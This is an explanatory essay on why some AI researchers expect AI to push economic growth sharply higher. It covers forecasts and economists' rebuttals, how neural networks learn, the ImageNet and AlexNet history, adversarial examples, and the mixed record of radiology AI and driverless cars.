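# Why some Silicon Valley researchers expect AI to transform the economy: two decades of machine-learning results

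## What these researchers expect, and the terms needed to follow their reasons

Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification, the car and the internet. The economist Charles Jones uses this rate as his baseline in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Some of the people who build artificial intelligence expect the rate to rise at least fivefold within a decade or two, a change they compare to the Industrial Revolution. World output once took centuries to double, but more recently it has doubled about every 20 to 25 years, according to the host of Hear This Idea in *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. Epochal growth, meaning sustained growth of roughly 10 percent a year or more in a rich economy, would be another such jump.

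Their main reason is a series of experiments since about 2006 in which general learning methods, given more data and computing power, have repeatedly passed limits that specialists had thought were firm.

Only some AI researchers expect AI to transform the economy. In the 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median employee of an AI company expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, the same as the median academic economist. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that growth would stay close to 2 percent even with AI.

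### The forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in the New York Times in February 2026 that AI could push economic growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. According to Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, raised the possibility of sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year once AI meaningfully speeds up science. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a higher figure in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised his readers on X to start "pricing in economic doublings" when thinking about the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post.

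The economists Moll and Imas (2026) dispute all three statements in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They read Douglas as forecasting growth of 100 percent a year, but his statement doesn't imply that. To double twice in ten years, the economy would have to grow about 15 percent a year, and to double three times, about 23 percent. Either rate would put him between Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who say what growth could be but don't give a probability.

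Small differences in a growth rate become very large differences in output over time, because each year's growth builds on the last. At a growth rate *g*, an economy doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
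| 15% | 5 | 4 times | 8.1 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | 51 times |

Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate that implies. For people to become twice as rich, growth has to be only 4.7 percent a year. For them to become ten times as rich, it has to be 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich. Moll and Imas's own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, which they call massive, and they have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

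Output per person has grown by large multiples before, but double-digit growth would produce them much faster. In the United States, output per person rose nearly twentyfold in about 150 years, growing at about 2 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, the same increase would take 31 years. Anyone who predicts growth this fast has to explain what would make factories, hospitals and building sites change about five times as fast as they have in the past.

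The economist Tom Cunningham made the widest collection of such forecasts, covering 2025 to 2035, and sorted the forecasters into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". Most of the insiders expect 3 to 30 percent a year, while most of the economists expect 0.1 to 1.5 percent. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes his chart as showing two groups with almost no overlap, with nearly all the economists below 3 percent.

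The gap is real, but the numbers do not all measure the same thing. The longer draft of Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) has a table of what each forecaster expects AI to add to annual growth, whereas Amodei's 10 to 15 percent is the whole growth rate. Some entries in the table are for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 percent is for labour productivity, or output per unit of work. Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percent is for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The choice of measure can change a forecast's figure considerably. A Bank for International Settlements study assumes that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth and finds that GDP is almost 30 percent higher after ten years, so the table lists it at 2.5 percent.

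The estimates also cover different regions. Acemoglu's is for the United States, the European Central Bank's 0.29 percent is for the euro area, and the 30 percent from the research group Epoch AI is for the whole world. The 30 percent comes from a simulation run with its default settings, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the team was surprised by how quickly the simulated economy took off.

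The forecasts also differ in which AI systems they consider, and this probably matters more than the difference in units. Acemoglu, like Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, estimates what existing systems will do once firms adopt them. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that this in effect assumes AI will get no better. Amodei and Aschenbrenner forecast the effects of systems that did not exist when they wrote. Someone could accept all of Acemoglu's arithmetic and still expect enough growth to transform the economy if AI keeps improving. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the technical record, which takes some vocabulary to read.

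### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, which is an adjustable number called a parameter. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rule that turns an input into an output, but in a neural network the programmer writes only the layout of the units, and training sets the parameters using examples.

A toy network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, estimates how many minutes a courier needs for a trip. One unit multiplies the distance in kilometres by *a*, and the next multiplies the result by *b*. Both parameters start at 2. The first example is a trip of 2 kilometres that took 12 minutes. The network's answer is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is four minutes short. Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the answer is. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is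 16.

Training next adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Raising *b* from 2 to 2.01 increases the answer to 8.04 minutes and lowers the loss to about 15.7. In this example, raising *a* by the same amount has the same effect, so both should go up. Setting each to 2.32 brings the answer to 10.8 minutes and the loss down to about 1.5. Training then repeats this with one trip after another, changing the parameters a little each time, until the loss stops falling.

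Nudging parameters one at a time works when there are only two. With a billion, it would mean running the network a billion times for every small adjustment, which is too slow to be practical. Backpropagation avoids this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus. A single backward pass calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter.

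In real networks, a typical unit passes on its total if the total is positive and zero if it is negative, which puts a bend in the graph of its output. The toy network has no such bend, so only the product of *a* and *b* matters, and its two layers can do no more than one. With bends, extra layers let a network represent much more complicated relations between input and output.

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will predict new ones well. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and judge what the network has learned by its performance on this held-out test data. If the courier firm has records of 1,000 trips, it might train on 900 and measure the error on the other 100. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone in a research field can use to compare systems. Benchmarks have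 made the progress since 2006 easy to see, but test questions can leak into training data, and a high score may not mean that a system can do a job well.

Language models learn in the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next piece of text as the right answer. The loss measures how badly the model predicted that next piece. Nobody has to label the text, so almost any writing can be used for training. This first and broadest stage is called pretraining. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score from a set rule, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

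Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, each parameter needs about six operations for each piece of text: two to run the network forwards and four for the backward pass. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 100 billion pieces of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of text doubles the compute. Researchers use "scale" to mean model size, the amount of training text and compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from these quantities.

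### From better models to faster growth

The case for epochal growth links five claims, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Results improved as researchers scaled up models, data and training compute.
2. They will go on improving.
3. The improvement will extend to most of the tasks that people do for pay.
4. Firms will put the systems to use.
5. Economic growth will rise sharply as a result.

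The insiders are most confident about past improvement. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that the scaling laws now have more than a decade of evidence behind them. His statement of them is also broader than the formulas. Strictly, a scaling law predicts only loss, which measures how well a model guesses the next piece of text. In his January essay, Amodei writes that systems with more compute and more training tasks get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill. Whether a falling loss brings useful skills needs checking case by case, as does whether the gains came from scale or from a change of method made at the same time.

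The forecast of continued improvement is an extrapolation. Amodei expects that another year or two of the same trend would probably produce what he calls powerful AI, although in January he acknowledged that it could be considerably further out. One worry is that the trend now depends on a different kind of training. Earlier gains came from pretraining on ever more text, while developers now put growing effort into reinforcement learning, building practice environments in which models learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei's interviewer suggested that the need to build in such skills hints that models lack people's general ability to learn. Amodei replied that treating reinforcement learning as different from pretraining is a red herring. In *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood is wary of how elastic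 the idea of the trend has become. He compares it to Moore's law, the old rule about the steady improvement of computer chips, which people reinterpreted to keep it in use.

An AI system can be superb at one task and useless at the next, so the range of tasks AI can do is a separate question from how much it improves. These researchers have a very broad range in mind. Amodei defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and capable of working alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment by computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* that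 leading laboratories and researchers are converging on the prediction that systems matching people in virtually all cognitive domains may arrive within a decade. To judge whether AI could become this general, it helps to know whether a method that worked on one problem also worked on others without experts rebuilding it each time.

Some insiders are more hesitant about adoption. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume. Economists call this spread diffusion, the passage of a technology from its first working version into ordinary use. A laboratory result provides almost no evidence about diffusion, so the evidence has to come from what hospitals, law firms and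 software companies did after the result came out.

Even wide adoption of AI may not bring fast growth. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He blames "weak links", tasks that are hard to replace and that limit total output even when everything around them becomes cheap. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published that September by Anthropic's own institute, shows growth reaching 15 percent a year only in its "extreme" scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

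A chain of claims like this is weaker than it seems. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 33 percent chance. Even at 90 percent for each claim, the conclusion has only a 59 percent chance. This helps explain how people who agree about AI's capabilities can disagree so much about its economic effects. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think the explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they regard economic growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years as extremely unlikely, and they suspect that insiders are extrapolating to the whole economy from what they see around them.

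## Image recognition, 2006 to 2015

Image recognition is the task of naming what a photograph shows. Neural networks became the dominant method after 2012, and between 2011 and 2015 the winning error rate in the field's main contest fell from 26 percent to under 4 percent. Few researchers in 2006 would have predicted this. Neural networks had one well-known practical success, a system for reading handwritten cheques that Yann LeCun developed at Bell Labs and banks used in the 1990s. The networks did badly on larger and more varied pictures, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier method that looks for the widest gap between two classes of examples. A writer who was a graduate student at Princeton in 2008 recalled in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that he had gathered from his lecture and textbook that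 neural networks "had become a backwater".

Jeff Dean, who went on to lead Google's AI research, thought as an undergraduate in 1990 that neural networks just needed more computing power. He wrote his thesis on training them with many processors at once and hoped that 64 would be enough. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022), he estimates that they needed about a million times the power of a 1990 computer, which machines began to reach around 2008. The sceptics were right about the networks that people could build in the 1990s, but wrong to expect much the same from bigger ones.

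### Deep networks, graphics chips and ImageNet

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who had helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, kept working on neural networks when the field had little support. In 2006 his group published a way to train deep networks (those with many layers) one layer at a time. Each layer first learned to model patterns in unlabelled data, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network using labelled examples. The method brought some researchers back to neural networks, though later image networks skipped the unlabelled-data step.

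The computing power came from graphics chips, or GPUs, made for video games. A GPU contains many small processors that draw different parts of the screen at the same time. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a programmer can divide them among the processors in the same way. Dean mentions speed-ups from graphics chips of nearly 20 times in 2004 and up to 72.6 times in 2008. CUDA, which the chip maker Nvidia announced in 2006, made this much easier by letting programmers run ordinary calculations on Nvidia's chips. Investors saw little market for it, and downloads fell for three years after 2009.

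Hinton's group was an early user of CUDA. DiMarco (2023), a member of Toronto's computing staff, recalls that the department's first Nvidia server card cost many thousands of dollars, but CUDA also ran on cheaper gaming cards, so the department could afford several. In 2009 the group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech. *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton) reported that such networks beat the established methods at identifying speech sounds in a standard set of recordings. Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. He recalled that when he then asked Nvidia for a free one, the company refused.

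Microsoft's speech researchers tried neural networks after Hinton visited in the summer of 2009, and their first prototypes improved accuracy by more than 30 percent, according to *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016). Microsoft put the technology into products in 2011 and Google followed in August 2012, so the first commercial gains came before the famous result in image recognition.

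That result also needed a great many labelled pictures. Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 because she had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. Her earlier collection had 9,000 images in 101 categories. For ImageNet she took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and collected candidate pictures from the web. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, finished in two years, with three people checking each of the 14 million images. A mentor had told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". When she published ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it only a poster session.

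Li then turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winner's error was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Both winning programs used features that people had designed, such as numerical summaries of the edges around a point, and learned only how to sort images by those features.

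### How AlexNet worked

In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet competition with a neural network, now called AlexNet, that learned its own features from the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Their paper with Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes eight layers with 60 million parameters.

AlexNet's first five layers use convolution, which means sliding a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. If a row of pixels has brightness 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, and a filter multiplies each pixel by −1 and its right-hand neighbour by 1, then adds the two, the results along the row are 0, 0, 7, 0. The 7 marks an edge, and the same two weights would find that edge anywhere in the picture. In AlexNet, training sets the weights. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering an 11-by-11 patch in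 three colours, which takes about 35,000 weights. Connecting 96 units to every value in the image would take more than 14 million, and each unit could detect its pattern in only one place.

Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones. In Hinton's example of recognising a bird, one layer detects edges, the next finds corners where edges meet, and higher layers respond to a beak-like angle near a head-like circle. Some layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid and makes a feature's exact position less important.

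Each total then goes through a rectified linear unit, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Older networks used S-shaped curves, such as tanh, that flatten out at both ends. The flat ends slow learning because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so three such units in a row shrink the training signal to about a millionth of its size. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for any positive input. In a test on a smaller set of images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a 25 percent training error six times faster than one with tanh.

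The last three layers connect every unit to all the units in the layer before, and they hold most of the network's 60 million parameters. Picking one category out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supply only about 12 million bits to determine those parameters, and there was a serious danger that the network would memorise its training pictures. Krizhevsky's team added shifted and mirrored copies of each picture to the training data. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the last three layers with a probability of one half, choosing afresh for every training example, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit being active. At test time all the units stay on, and the program halves their outputs to keep the totals about the same. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted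 badly.

Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025). The network was too big for one card's three gigabytes of memory, so he split it across both. Each full training run took five to six days.

The team's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. That entry used extra ImageNet pictures, and with only the standard training set the error was 16.4 percent. The winner's error rate was about two fifths lower than the runner-up's, but its accuracy was about 85 percent against 74 percent, so Parloff is wrong to describe it as almost twice as accurate as its nearest competitor.

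### How much of the gain came from scale

LeCun had described a very similar network in 1998, with seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had only one more layer but a thousand times as many parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effects of several design choices separately. A step that evened out the brightness of neighbouring features cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, and a change to how the network shrank its grids cut it by 0.3. Using two cards and twice as many filters in most of the convolutional layers cut it by 1.2 points compared with a smaller network on one card. None of these changes accounts for much of AlexNet's 11-point lead over the runner-up.

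Larger networks also required better training methods. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older S-shaped units, and dropout kept a network of this size from memorising its training set. The newer units and dropout were general techniques for training networks and used no expert knowledge of dogs or ships. The team concluded that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", an early form of the argument that Richard Sutton later made in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". Hsu reports that Sutskever had believed from the start that performance would improve with more data, and had persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet for that reason.

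The error rate kept falling after 2012, as the contest's winners show.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Deeper networks accounted for much of these gains. Bigger datasets did not contribute, because the standard training set stayed at about 1.2 million images. By 2015, adding more layers had also started to cause a problem.

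He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that an ordinary network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18, with first-guess error rates of 28.5 and 27.9 percent respectively. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so memorisation did not explain the gap. In principle it should have been at least as good, because the 16 extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

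The Microsoft researchers added shortcuts that carry a block's input around its layers and add it to their output. If *x* is the input and *F*(*x*) is what the layers compute, the block outputs *F*(*x*) + *x*. For example, when the input is 5 and the best output is 5.1, the layers in a residual block have to learn only the difference of 0.1, rather than the full 5.1. Training can also push the layers' weights towards zero if the block should leave its input unchanged. The shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 percent without adding parameters.

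The method was a small change, but it removed an obstacle to greater depth and worked at 152 layers. A combination of networks built this way won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 percent. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, fewer than the 19.6 billion in a leading 19-layer network from the year before.

### What "human-level" meant

Researchers often compared these results with a human error rate of 5.1 percent, a figure that comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, reports that this volunteer practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, taking about a minute per image. For each picture, the volunteer chose up to five of the 1,000 categories and could consult 13 sample photographs of every category. A second volunteer, who practised on 100 images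 and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12 percent.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94 percent, the first below the human figure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the residual network with this result, but the same four researchers had already achieved it with an earlier design. The difference was small compared with the human figure's margin of error, which is about 1.1 percentage points either way because it is based on 1,500 images. The 4.94 percent also came from several networks combined, and the best single network had an error rate of 5.71 percent. The researchers cautioned that their result didn't show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

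The contest also rewarded knowledge that most people lack. ImageNet has more than 120 breeds of dog, and 37 percent of the first volunteer's mistakes involved fine distinctions between dogs, birds and other animals. Another 24 percent came from not realising that the right category was on the list. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, accounted for about a fifth of the errors made by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, but none of the volunteer's. By 2015 networks could match a practised volunteer at sorting web photographs into 1,000 fixed categories, which is a much narrower skill than seeing. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when little error remained.

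### The objections, then and now

About a year after AlexNet's win, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. The same change often fooled a second network trained on different images.

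In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that slightly altered images can fool these networks because each unit adds up a large number of weighted inputs. Many tiny changes can have a big effect if they all push the total the same way. With 150,000 inputs and weights of 0.01, changing every input by 0.01 can move the total by 15. The researchers proposed including such altered images, called adversarial examples, in the training data.

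This remedy helps, but the problem remains. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list a leading network hardened in this way that correctly identifies 79.7 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures on its first guess, but only 62.3 percent under a standard set of attacks. After a decade of work, networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision", according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. General progress in AI has not removed the weakness either. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with slightly altered images. This objection has held up well for jobs in which somebody has a reason to cheat, such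 as content moderation.

Critics also doubted that the networks could cope with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The contest drew its training and test images from the same collection, so a low error rate was little evidence that a network could handle other kinds. GoogLeNet had trouble with sketches, statues, plush toys and colour-filtered photographs. Broader training has eased this problem. CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI, learned to match images with text and can sort pictures into categories that a user describes in words. Salvatore and colleagues call its generalisation impressive, although it too is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

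A gap between networks and people remains, at least for networks trained on ImageNet's categories. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 odd pictures on which two hardened networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, but the two rates had to average half because exactly one network matched each choice. A more informative comparison used 17 other hardened networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

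The need for labels looked like the most serious limit on growth, since ImageNet had taken two years of paid work. In 2012 Google used 1,000 computers to train a network on 10 million unlabelled stills from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond strongly to cats. No unit responded strongly to cars, and the researchers couldn't identify what many of the others detected. Four years later Parloff reported that almost every commercial product still relied on labelled data and that learning without it "remains uncracked". Of the objections, this one has held up least well, because language models now learn from unlabelled text, and CLIP learned from images paired with text instead of a fixed list of categories.

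### What researchers and companies did next

Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012. Afterwards LeCun called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", but many veterans of the field were unconvinced, Hsu writes. A year earlier a Swiss laboratory's network, also trained on graphics chips, had won four image contests but changed few minds, because the datasets were small. The ImageNet result was harder to dismiss. The vast majority of entries to the ImageNet contest used deep convolutional networks in 2013, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. Hsu writes that neural networks also spread to almost all of the leading papers in computer vision, though almost none had used them before AlexNet.

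Much the same approach had now worked on speech and images, two fields with separate experts and separate traditions of hand-built features. Residual networks then won the 2015 contests for both naming and locating objects. These results were early evidence that one way of learning might work for many tasks. Speculation about jobs had already begun, with Markoff (2012) writing in the New York Times about robots that could replace human workers.

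Companies also moved quickly. Hinton and his two students formed a firm with no products and auctioned it in December 2012 from a hotel at Lake Tahoe. Google bought it for $44 million. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) treats the sale as the start of the industry's AI race. Facebook hired LeCun, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had led Google's experiment with the YouTube stills. Parloff reports that Google had two deep-learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 by 2016. Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres more than doubled in a year to $151 million, and its finance chief credited deep learning with most of the growth.

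Investors put a little over $7.5 billion into AI start-ups between 2011 and mid-2016, or about $1.5 billion a year. That was a large sum for a research field, but less than one ten-thousandth of US output. Consumers got better voice commands, translation and photo search, mostly from companies that already had huge amounts of data. People hoped for larger economic gains from medical imaging and self-driving cars.

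## Radiology and driving: two early forecasts of automation

After 2012, many forecasts of automation concerned reading medical scans and driving, two jobs that depend heavily on sight. The dates given in those forecasts have passed, so the two cases test how reliably laboratory results lead to economic change. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, are still in short supply in the United States and earn more than they did a decade ago. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, but they arrived years later than forecast and in a limited number of cities.

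### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The Decoder reports that he compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff without noticing. The economist Gans, who was in the room, writes that nobody on stage, including Richard Sutton, objected.

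Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would read images better than people from his advice that students stay away from radiology. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school and may then work for another thirty, so the advice made sense only if software would soon take over most of what radiologists do, not just the task of reading images.

Hinton has since accepted part of this criticism. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, and he now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together.

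### Scans in the laboratory and the clinic

Imaging models soon produced the kind of result Hinton had in mind. In 2017 a Stanford group released CheXNet, a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. On a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The comparison was small, with four radiologists and 420 X-rays, and neither the network nor the radiologists saw the patients' histories. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three quarters of the medical AI devices on its list.

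Most of these models perform one task on one kind of image, such as detecting lung nodules on chest scans. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60 percent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for only a minority of scans. This is partly because training a model requires many labelled examples, and there are few for rarer conditions.

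Accuracy also falls when a model is used at another hospital, by as much as 20 percentage points in the cases Mousa cites. John Zech and colleagues showed one way this can happen in a 2018 paper in PLOS Medicine. Their networks could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99 percent of the time. About a third of the X-rays in one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent in another, so a network trained on both could score well partly by recognising the hospital, which doesn't help at a hospital outside those two systems. Developers often don't discover such problems in time. Among the models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one.

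Doctors may also use software differently than developers expect. The FDA approved an early kind of computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms. Researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. This software came before deep learning, so its poor accuracy is weak evidence about current models. In a 2004 trial, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without prompts found 68 percent. Many of those with prompts seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image was clean, which could also happen with newer software.

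Newer software has done much better in breast screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the AI group, a deep-learning model scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest ones and one radiologist read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, with 44 percent fewer readings. This is good evidence that software can take over much of one common task in ordinary clinics, with a radiologist still looking at every image.

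Employers nevertheless want more radiologists. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over the decade, so the real increase was about 9 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives average pay of $571,000 for 2025, probably from a different survey. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

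Roughly half of American radiologists now use AI in some way. Uses include deciding which scans to read first, improving image quality and helping to summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. AI can save a lot of time on particular tasks. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But in a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19 percent of those who had begun piloting or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

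### Driverless cars from 2004 to 2026

An interviewee in Issue Number One (2026) said that AI in healthcare is much closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are now. He pointed out that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as a normal car.

The modern effort to automate driving began with three races organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. No vehicle finished, and the best got a little over 7 miles. Eighteen months later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and a Stanford car called Stanley won in just under seven hours. Stanley used lasers to find safe ground nearby, then learned from those examples to recognise similar ground farther ahead with its camera. In 2007 DARPA moved the race to the streets of a disused air base,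 with no pedestrians or traffic lights. Six cars finished the course, which required them to merge, park and give way to other traffic.

Google hired several people from the winning teams and started its own project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for 2021. General Motors planned to open a self-driving taxi service in San Francisco in 2019, and in April of that year Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of this happened on time. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

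Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. That is about 7 percent of the million rides a day Waymo had in mind in 2018, when it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars. At an assumed $20 a ride, fares would total about $500 million a year, less than 0.002 percent of US output.

The safety record is good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that, over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025, or one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 264,000. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271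 millions de miles*, writes that the gap was wider for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the result depends on the method of comparison.

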